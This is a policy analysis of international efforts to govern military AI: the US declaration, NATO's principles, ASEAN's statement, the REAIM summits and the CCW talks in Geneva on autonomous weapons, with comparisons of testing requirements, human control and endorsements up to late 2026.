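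In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The memo also acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons, according to *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (Associated Press, 2026). It bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026). This ban removes an outside check on the government's use of AI, but it doesn't contradict the declaration, which is about a state's own ability to switch off its systems.

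The memo's order to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could matter more. Steene and Jenks use that directive as their example of senior oversight because it requires reviews before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. If the update keeps those reviews, the United States will still follow part of a declaration it no longer promotes.

### How NATO means to apply its principles

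NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The strategy commits NATO and its members to six principles for the AI systems they develop or consider deploying. The strategy and later documents give some detail on how to apply these principles.

| Principle | What it means | How NATO means to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI complies with national and international law | NATO assesses risks or impacts before it deploys a system |
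| Responsibility and accountability | People use judgment and care, and a human is clearly responsible | No specific procedure; the 2024 strategy lists accountability in human-machine teams among the issues that need attention |
| Explainability and traceability | People can understand a system and trace how it was built | Review of sources and methods, with checks at NATO or national level |
| Reliability | A system has defined uses and is safe, secure and robust in them | Testing and certification throughout its life |
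| Governability | A system works as intended, and people can intervene if it doesn't | Suitable controls for operators, including ways to disengage or deactivate it |
| Bias mitigation | Developers minimise unintended bias | Checks on applications and on the data behind them |

NATO's Data and AI Review Board, with one nominee from each member country, is supposed to turn these principles into routine procedures. NATO's head of data and AI policy, Nikos Loutas, said the board exists so that the principles are not just theoretical, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. The board produces toolkits and has been working on a certification standard.

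If a NATO headquarters wanted software that marks military vehicles in satellite images, the project's manager would, under the board's plan, periodically fill in a self-assessment against the six principles. Once the standard exists, the headquarters would also have to comply with it. Because it is a "process standard", it would presumably cover how the team built and tested the software, without setting a maximum error rate for identifying vehicles.

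NATO makes the toolkit and the certificate optional for its members, so the Netherlands could ignore both if its army bought the same software. The members have committed to the principles, but the detailed procedures bind only NATO's own bodies. This is a large gap because most of the alliance's weapons belong to its members.

### Safety and the search for an edge

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024, largely in response to generative AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the official summary had few details. The six principles stayed the same. The main addition on safety was a plan for an alliance-wide testing system that uses the test centres of DIANA, NATO's technology accelerator. NATO also wants assessment templates, skilled testers and access to specialised laboratories. It says responsible adoption should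 reflect the General Assembly's "landmark resolution" on AI, presumably the American-led one of March 2024, which covers only civilian uses.

Both strategies are also meant to keep NATO ahead of its rivals. In 2021 NATO described AI as an opportunity to strengthen its "technological edge", and in 2024 it said it was vital to use generative AI as soon as possible, where applicable. Even the review board is meant to help deliver a "qualitative advantage" over competitors and potential adversaries, and it must not create unnecessary barriers to adoption.

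NATO can consistently want AI that is both safe and better than Russia's, because safety failures, such as a drone attacking its own side's trucks, also make weapons less effective. But wanting this is different from treating AI as a shared risk. Most of the dangers in NATO's strategies come from adversaries, who might sabotage allied systems or spread disinformation, and the alliance doesn't propose to manage those dangers jointly with them. Russia could see NATO's principles as a way to make its opponent's weapons more reliable.

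The two aims conflict over timing. If tests show that a system fails in fog, fixing it may take six months, and a commander who expects an attack in three months may want it anyway. The strategies don't settle which aim should take priority. New initiatives since 2024 have mostly been about speed.

NATO had not replaced either AI strategy by 30 November 2026, when it updated *Innovation and technology*. In June 2025 its leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which members aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. The plan encourages them to "accept risk", which probably refers to financial and procurement risks as much as to the risk of dangerous machines. In July 2026 the leaders added a counter-drone programme worth more than $40 billion over five years and a goal of having five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027.

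A NATO range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. Work on the certification standard seems to be going more slowly. NATO's timeline shows the board starting this work in February 2023 but has no entry for its completion.

### ASEAN's statement

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their statement in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. Their countries buy weapons from different suppliers and generally avoid choosing between the United States and China, and the statement names no adversary. It lists the risks as an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence on AI and a lower threshold for conflict (ASEAN, 2025). These could hurt any state in the region, so the statement comes closest of the three to treating military AI as a shared risk, though the ministers also stress their common interest in the benefits.

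The ministers committed to promoting responsible use, helping members with less AI expertise catch up, building up cooperation through existing cyber-defence bodies, and encouraging their working groups with outside partners to discuss AI. The commitments use the verbs "promote", "develop" and "encourage", so a government could keep all four without changing any weapon or procedure.

The ministers' strongest statement is that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". Under it, an officer whose drone hit a school could not blame the software, but it does not limit what the drone may attack. The ministers recognise the need for safeguards on human judgment and control only in the preamble.

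ASEAN defence ministers returned to the subject in Kuala Lumpur later that year. Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, announced that they would adopt a joint statement on AI cooperation in defence, with almost the same title as the February text (The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025)). They also planned to approve joint naval exercises with the United States, China, India and South Korea. The ministers then met their counterparts from outside the region, including the United States, China and Russia, and agreed to share information and continue confidence-building measures on security challenges in general, according to Malay Mail (2025).

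The emphasis on catching up is practical, because a country with no military AI engineers can't do much testing, whatever agreements it signs. A report from RSIS, a Singapore research school, on a workshop of ASEAN defence institutes describes differences in members' AI abilities as a key challenge.

Some Latin American and African governments have sought a treaty instead. In 2023, nine Latin American states, with Nigeria, Sierra Leone and others, proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The protocol is only a draft and covers much less than military AI as a whole.

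### Testing before use

Testing is a good requirement for comparing the three texts because it is concrete and almost all armed forces say they want it.

| Text | Wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| US declaration | States "should ensure" that systems undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" | A recommendation that endorsing states promise to implement |
| NATO principles | Systems "will be subject to testing and assurance" | A firmer political commitment, with test centres and planned certification |
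| ASEAN statement | Nothing on testing; a preamble clause on "appropriate safeguards" | No commitment to test |

NATO's wording is firmer, while the American wording is more detailed. If engineers use pictures of snow to retrain army software that spots artillery in drone footage, the army should keep testing it under both texts, because both cover a system's whole life. Under the American text alone, states should also make sure that updates to self-learning or continuously updating systems have not weakened critical safety features. ASEAN's wording is loose enough that a member could send two officers to a workshop and reasonably say that it was promoting responsible use.

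The word "appropriate" weakens the American measure, but some flexibility is sensible. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, so payroll software needs less testing than a missile. A bigger weakness is that both texts require tests but don't require systems to pass them. They set no maximum error rate, so a state could field a system after a bad result without breaking either commitment on testing. That would leave only the vaguer measures about safeguards and care.

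### Existing practice or a new standard

The members of these groups can be criticized for promising to do what they were already doing. This is largely true of the United States. According to Steene and Jenks, the bias measure is based on an existing Pentagon principle, and the Pentagon already required senior reviews of autonomous weapons. NATO says that it based its principles on "existing and widely accepted" commitments and that some members already had their own. The Blaze reported that Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, dismissed the Maryland meeting as information sharing rather than policymaking.

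A State Department official replied that the aim was "building practical capacity". This answer suits some members better than others. Malawi's army, for example, gains little from the Pentagon's promise to keep reviewing US weapons, but it could use a template for its own reviews and someone to explain it. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that armed forces mainly want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively, and can learn from each other.

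Common procedures are also useful among allies who fight together. If a German unit relies on Dutch software to tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, the unit needs to know how the Dutch tested the software. A shared format for test results would help the Germans check whether the tests included German vehicles. This is probably the strongest argument for NATO's approach, but it holds only if members use the tools, which are voluntary.

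Efforts to bring other states into a common standard have been less successful. Support for the American declaration nearly doubled in a year, but the main rivals of the United States stayed out, and the United States then lost interest. According to Bruun and colleagues, some governments also told the UN Secretary-General that initiatives outside the United Nations risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts.

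Still, the declaration's text and training plans could be useful without American leadership. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of that training, led by middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain.

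## The REAIM summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Horowitz and Kahn have in mind for this training, bring together governments, companies and researchers. They took place in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (2026), and each ended with a voluntary text. The latest text is the most practical and has the fewest supporters. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, but neither has endorsed the third.

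### Why the summits meet outside the United Nations

The first summit resulted from a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). But the summit did not attempt a treaty. States were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the Government of the Netherlands (2022) left that subject to "the appropriate fora". The government wanted to discuss military AI in general, including software that only advises a commander.

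The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended on 15 and 16 February, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The participants acknowledged in their final text that AI develops mainly in the civilian sector, so officials who write rules for military software need to hear from the engineers who build it. That is hard to arrange in the UN talks on ICT security, where any state can object to a company's accreditation. Companies also had their own reasons to attend, because they were given space to exhibit their products at the summits in both The Hague and Seoul.

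Meeting outside the UN also let the hosts choose their guests. TechSpot reported that they did not invite Russia in 2023. The summits have no consensus rule, so a state that dislikes a text can decline to endorse it but cannot block it. This makes it easier to finish a text, but the states that stay out may be the ones whose weapons most worry the others.

### From The Hague to Seoul

The Hague summit's Call to Action, published by REAIM (2023), has 25 points. In most of them, the participants recognise, note or stress something. In one, they recognise that a state that adopts AI too late may suffer a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. They admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the consequences of military AI. They promise to work to keep humans responsible for decisions, and invite states to develop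 national strategies.

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore co-hosted it, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. The resulting Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs and identifies the uses of AI that deserve particular attention, including weapons, decision support in combat and cyber operations. It also states that responsibility can never be transferred to machines, and ASEAN's defence ministers used almost the same wording five months later.

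The Blueprint is still mostly a list of views. Seventeen of its paragraphs open with verbs such as "affirm", "recognize" and "stress". The other three open with "commit", but the commitments are to hold more discussions and to cooperate on helping states with less expertise.

### What the 2026 text asks for

Bruun and colleagues record that the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to 4 and 5 February 2026. About 1,200 people attended, according to Ermert (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the summit's aim as "moving from principles to implementation".

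The outcome, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, contains 21 invitations to states, companies and others. Sixteen begin with an action verb, such as "conduct" or "maintain", although some of the actions are vague, such as promoting something. The table covers the main subjects.

| Subject | Wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | "Ensure" that states and individuals remain accountable | An act, with no method given |
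| Operating procedures | "Identify and adopt" procedures that secure accountability | An act |
| Training | "Ensure" that operators and commanders receive appropriate training | An act |
| Testing | "Promote" robust testing and "integrate" it into doctrine and procurement | An act, mainly in the second half |
| Records | "Maintain" audit trails and ways to report incidents | An act |
| Chains of command | "Encourage the delineation" of clear chains | Encouragement |
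| Risk assessment | "Consider" assessments before deployment and use | Thought |
| Decision support | "Emphasise" that software should support human judgement and not replace it | A statement of view |
| Reliability, bias and explainability | "Recognise" the challenges | Recognition of a concern |
| National oversight | Share "appropriate" information "where consistent with national security" | A voluntary act |
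| Crisis communication | "Considering" arrangements to reduce the risk of escalation | Thought |

Suppose an army has software that marks enemy vehicles in drone footage, which its engineers tested over open farmland in summer. In winter, a brigade wants to use it over snow-covered forest. Under the line on testing, each system should be linked to the uses for which engineers have tested and validated it. The forest is a new use, so the army should test the software again. The operators should also have gone through a familiarisation phase and know that the software might confuse a snow-covered lorry with an armoured vehicle.

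The wording on risk is weaker. The army need only "consider" assessing risk and updating the assessment when the environment changes. If it skips the assessment and the brigade hits a school bus, the audit trail should show what the software proposed and which officer approved it. Investigators could then establish who was responsible if the army had set out a clear chain of command, which the participants only encourage.

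A rival would learn very little about any of this. Under the line on national oversight, the army could publish the rank of the officer who approves new AI systems but keep the winter test results secret. Each state decides for itself what is "consistent with national security". A rival that cannot see the results has no more reason than before to slow down its own programme.

Crisis communication would help rivals more. If two navies' warning systems had already reacted to each other, a working hotline might keep the incident from escalating, though probably too late to prevent the first shot. Crisis communication is one of the few measures on the list that require cooperation between opponents, and the participants only suggest considering it.

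The 2026 text is also less demanding than the Blueprint on human control. In Seoul, the participants called for appropriate measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". In A Coruña, they referred to human judgement and to a degree of human involvement that depends on the context, but not to human control over force. According to Ermert, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, told the summit that requiring a human to always trigger a weapon was outdated even for conventional systems. He wanted clear responsibility along the whole chain of command, which is close to the text's approach. Like ASEAN's statement, this approach leaves open what the weapon itself may do.

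The participants looked further ahead than before. They anticipated that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentioned artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. This passage is in the paragraph that opens with "Recognise", and it has no corresponding action.

### Nuclear weapons in the three texts

The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons, but the Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" that people stay involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use these weapons. The word "informing" means this would cover software that scans satellite data for missile launches, as well as any system that could launch a weapon. A state could still use such software, but people would have to stay involved before its warning shaped a decision.

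The Blueprint's line on human control of nuclear weapons got most of the attention in Seoul, and AFP used it as the headline of *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). According to Just Security, the line was also the main reason China did not support the Blueprint. The United States endorsed the Blueprint with the line included.

In September 2025, Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof called on UN members to accept a binding rule requiring human control over any use of nuclear weapons, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). Less than five months later, the Netherlands endorsed *Pathways to Action*, which does not mention nuclear weapons. The document's line on decision support is general enough to apply to a nuclear warning system, but a nuclear-armed state could easily argue that it had never accepted a rule on its arsenal.

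Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, find the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their weapons. This explains those states' resistance to a treaty better than it explains the omission, since the United States had accepted a voluntary version in 2024, under a different president. The drafters may have left nuclear weapons out to bring China back, but China did not return.

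### The Global Commission's advice

The call for a binding nuclear agreement came from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch government announced the commission at the first summit and set it up in March 2024. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and its 18 commissioners came from fields such as law, computer science and strategic studies, according to Edinburgh Law School. They included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. The defence ministries of Britain, Kenya, Singapore and Spain were among those that commented on the draft.

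The Commission published its final report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), on 24 September 2025. The title refers to building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development. Harjani and Liu compare the report's five core recommendations with *Pathways to Action* and find only the first two there:

1. Anchor the development and use of military AI in ethical principles and international law.
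2. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
3. Conclude a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control.
4. Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
5. Develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge among states.

Harjani and Liu suggest that states left out the fourth and fifth because new bodies need money and staff. Their count slightly understates progress on the fifth, because the participants agreed to promote regional centres of excellence, "knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contact points, which could do some of the same work without a central network. On the fourth, the participants only called on future hosts to strengthen links with industry.

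The nuclear recommendation is the only one of the five that would require a new treaty. Participants in A Coruña could have called for such a treaty, though a voluntary text could not create one. Instead, they took note of the Commission's recommendations and singled out the less contentious ones, such as responsibility by design and oversight.

In UNODA's *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM* (2025), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed to another red line in the report, against using AI to select and engage targets autonomously. *Pathways to Action* does not prohibit any weapon or use of AI. Denise Garcia, a commissioner, told the A Coruña summit that states must outlaw the use of AI in decisions to deploy nuclear weapons and need binding rules on autonomous weapons.

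### Who endorsed the texts

Counts vary because governments can endorse a text after the summit ends.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 by 13 March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 by 12 September 2024 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on 5 February, 40 by 26 February, 45 by 6 July 2026 | No | No |

GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives the first figure, though the Dutch foreign minister spoke of more than 60 countries on the day. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives the second. For A Coruña, Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 states attending had signed on the closing day. The later counts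 are from Harjani and Liu and from Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026).

Fewer governments also came to Spain than to Seoul, where 96 sent representatives, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. Endorsements equalled about 64% of attendance in Seoul and, by July, 53% in A Coruña. The share was still clearly lower in A Coruña, but the gap was smaller than on the closing day, when the share was 41%.

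The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 endorsers. The most important departure since 2024 is the United States. In 2023, every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia backed the Call to Action, but only Britain and France are on the 2026 list. Pakistan is the only other nuclear-armed state on it. Ukraine, which did not attend the first summit, endorsed the 2026 declaration. Israel, which attended in 2023 without signing, is again not among the endorsers.

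Twenty-four of the 45 endorsers belong to NATO, and none belongs to BRICS. The rest are spread across several continents and include Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Kenya, Ghana, Chile and the Philippines. But most of the states with the largest armed forces did not endorse the text. Although the United States did not sign, a Chinese or Indian official could reasonably regard it as a text by America's allies.

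### Why support fell

Waldersee's report from the summit gives no official explanation from Washington or Beijing for staying out. But American policy had changed. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI. Just Security quotes the US objection that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces. The United States also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

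The United States probably did not object mainly to the measures in *Pathways to Action*, since its own 2023 declaration had already recommended many of the same practices. The administration seems to object more to having international norms on military AI at all, even voluntary ones. China's position is harder to explain. Its main known objection in 2024 was to the nuclear line, which the 2026 text does not contain. China may have objected to something else, or seen little reason to accept limits that the United States had refused.

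Several delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection, are not among the endorsers, which fits the delegates' account but does not prove it. Harjani and Liu also blame the postponement, because they think it made the process lose momentum.

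Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible restrictions and the fear of limiting themselves when adversaries do not. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Two rivals who each skip half the tests face the same problem, and a voluntary agreement that neither main rival has joined does little to solve it.

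Harjani and Liu treat endorsements as a measure of how far states support limits on military AI, and call the 2026 figure a cause for concern. They argue that after three outcome documents, any further summit should focus on putting guardrails into practice. Carnegie Council had described the Seoul summit as one of the few venues where American and Chinese officials discussed the governance of military AI. The summits lose much of that value if neither government takes them seriously.

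However, a more demanding text can be expected to lose some signatures. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The verbs support Afina's view that the text had become more concrete. A state can "recognize" that training matters without doing anything, but if it endorses training before operational use, its army has to find instructors and time, or face questions about why it has not.

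But specificity cannot explain the whole fall in endorsements, including the American refusal, and many of the new measures are qualified by phrases such as "where appropriate". The Blueprint won 61 endorsements despite its most contentious passage, the line on nuclear weapons, although most of those states have no nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by accepting it. Ten governments endorsed *Pathways to Action* after the summit closed, and their delay was presumably due more to timing than to the strength of the text.

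The fall in signatories therefore seems to reflect both politics and real reluctance, and it is weak evidence that the summit format has stopped being useful. Smaller states can still use the text to set up training and testing. But the summits have become much less suited to agreeing restraint between rivals, because that depends more on which states are missing than on how many have signed.

### The fourth summit

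After the A Coruña summit, it was unclear whether there would be another. On 19 June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, Harjani reports. It will be the first REAIM summit in Africa. Kenya had co-hosted the Seoul summit and held regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025.

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the summit would focus on "practical implementation", through training, stronger institutions and closer work with industry, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in April 2027, Africa’s first*. Harjani argues that Kenya should not make another document for states to endorse its main goal, and suggests three alternatives:

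- Working groups could write guidelines on particular problems, an idea borrowed from the stalled US declaration.
- Companies could have a permanent forum. It could take up the voluntary guidelines for industry that UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched in A Coruña, with Microsoft among the collaborators.
- Regional consultations could expand to provide more training.

Working groups could probably add the most to the existing texts. In the winter forest example, a group of engineers and officers could specify how much a landscape has to change before an army should test its software again. Armies could still choose whether to follow its answer, but it would give a small army a more definite requirement than "robust" to put into a contract with a supplier.

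## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The REAIM organisers left autonomous weapons to talks in Geneva, where states have discussed them since 2014. Governments have come closer to a binding rule on military AI there than anywhere else. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to write an instrument on these weapons, but only after a night of drafting in which they dropped the commitment to make it a treaty.

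### A convention made of protocols

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its rules on weapons are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that consent to it.

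The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, because states agreed on it before armies were using the weapon regularly. States have added little to the CCW since then. They adopted a protocol on leftover explosives in 2003, but it deals mostly with clearing them up. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law on weapons in 30 years, which is slightly too harsh given the 2003 protocol.

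The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) notes that this lets individual great powers block decisions. It also lets them block procedure. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

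A state may want to veto a protocol it could decline to join, because the protocol would still affect states outside it. Their allies might refuse to fight alongside certain weapons, suppliers might stop selling them parts, and other governments would have an agreed standard to judge them by. The consensus rule lets one state stop the others from adopting a protocol through the CCW, even one that would bind only the states that join it.

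### From discussion to drafting

States decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. After three years of informal meetings, they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which, despite its name, is open to any party. The group wrote eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019, according to Digital Watch.

An attempt to go further failed in December 2021 at the CCW's previous review conference. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the states that blocked it, according to Kahn (2021) in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*. Switzerland (2021) told the conference on behalf of 16 states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, that the result of the experts' work "disappointed us deeply".

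In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "carefully crafted formula" when he read it out at a UN meeting (Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). "Elements" are building blocks for an agreement. The mandate also included the phrase "without prejudging its nature", so a state could help draft a ban without accepting that the ban would ever bind it.

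### What the experts agreed

The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Some accounts give the date as 5 September because In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for letting a session run past its deadline, and delegates finished early that Saturday morning.

The report has four main parts. To see how they work, suppose an army launches a drone that circles over 20 square kilometres for two hours and dives at any tank it finds.

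A system fits the description of an autonomous weapon if it can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those steps. A United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting records in den Bosch stressing that capability matters, not the designer's purpose. The drone would therefore count even if its makers had meant it mainly for reconnaissance. It would also count if officers had told it only what kind of object to look for, such as tanks. But if they had identified a particular tank formation themselves and sent the drone against it, the drone would apparently not count.

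The description covers "lethal" systems, a word that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping, according to SIPRI. The word may exclude less than it seems to. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), still covers systems that an army uses only to damage objects.

The two-tier approach prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. In the December draft, the first tier covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody can use lawfully. It also forbids using a system if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A drone that confuses tanks with bin lorries might therefore be legal over an empty desert but illegal over a town.

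Most of the first tier restates existing law, which already prohibits an army from using an indiscriminate weapon, whatever technology it uses. Restating the law is useful if it stops a government from arguing that the old rules do not fit software, but it does not ban any weapon that is now lawful.

**Human judgement and control.** This is the main part of the second tier. The December draft gave it practical content:

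- officers limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself;
- the system cannot significantly change its own mission without a person intervening;
- the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command.

An officer would limit the drone to 20 square kilometres and two hours, and the software could not extend either limit on its own. The final report keeps the requirement of control and judgement and some of the measures, though Panama regretted the removal of some of the practical guidance.

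**Measures over a system's life.** Before and during deployment, states review whether the weapon is legal, test it, train its operators and make sure people understand what it is likely to do in different conditions. Separate measures cover responsibility, including investigation when something goes wrong.

None of this is binding. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Turkey stated for the record that words such as "must" reflect only each state's existing obligations, and that the elements should not become the basis for a treaty. A government could accept the whole report on those terms without changing its procurement plans.

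### What the text lost

The final version is weaker than the earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several cuts and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The table shows the main losses beside the earlier wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discussed the July draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

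| Subject | Earlier wording | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Design | December: states must take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | No reference to design or development |
| Applicable law | December: "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | December: "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
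| Performance | July: systems must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No reference |
| Targets | December: use restricted to "military objects" | No such restriction; it had gone by July |
| Modified weapons | December: states review changes that significantly affect targeting | Left for further work |

The loss of the design clause is probably the most serious. A rule on use requires an officer to limit the drone's search area, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to build a drone that accepts such a limit. Without a rule on design, an army may discover after buying 5,000 drones that the software has no such setting.

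The September cut on performance removed a general requirement of predictability that the December draft had also lacked. The chair or the states had added it by July, so the group was not simply retreating from one strong text.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but its account fits well with what governments said at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Panama said the ethical considerations were missing, and France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons as unresolved. Human Rights Watch may slightly overstate the loss on applicable law, because In den Bosch described the control requirement as serving "international law applicable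 in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law.

The most important phrase may also have changed slightly. The December draft called for "human judgement and control", but the United States and Turkey both spoke of "control and human judgment" when they described the agreed text. In that order, "human" need not apply to "control", so a government could argue that a limit built into the software is enough control. Italy said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly".

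The July draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, and the Red Cross asked the group to add one. A drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle in a valley, for example, would have to recognise when a soldier has dropped the rifle and is surrendering, or is too badly wounded to fight. The Red Cross finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

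It also wanted to restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus is a military target while it carries troops, but an hour later it may be full of schoolchildren. A tank does not change in this way, so a delay between programming the weapon and the attack is less dangerous.

Supporters of a treaty still urged states to build on the report, which Human Rights Watch called "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". The United States praised its description of autonomous weapons and its paragraphs on control. Both camps could welcome the report because they had not decided its purpose.

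### Five days in November

The parties were to decide that at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. On 22 October, 50 pro-treaty states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). A slower version, with a protocol by 2028, attracted wider support.

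*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia disrupted the first day with a dispute over observers' rights. The delegates then worked largely behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he gives the successive wordings and roughly when each appeared.

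| When | The task in the draft | What the change removed | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | | A clear majority backed this starting point |
| Thursday evening | In brackets: "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Agreement that there would be negotiations, or a treaty | Løvold blames the United States and Russia |
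| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law | New rules as the main purpose | A compromise aimed at both |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" | Certainty that the whole text would bind | Concessions by the majority to both |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol | The same |
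| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force | The same |
| About 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate", and the two tiers | Russia, reportedly |

Square brackets mark words that states haven't agreed on. The alternative that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate, so accepting it would have given the experts much the same work as before. By then delegates had also added wording so that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

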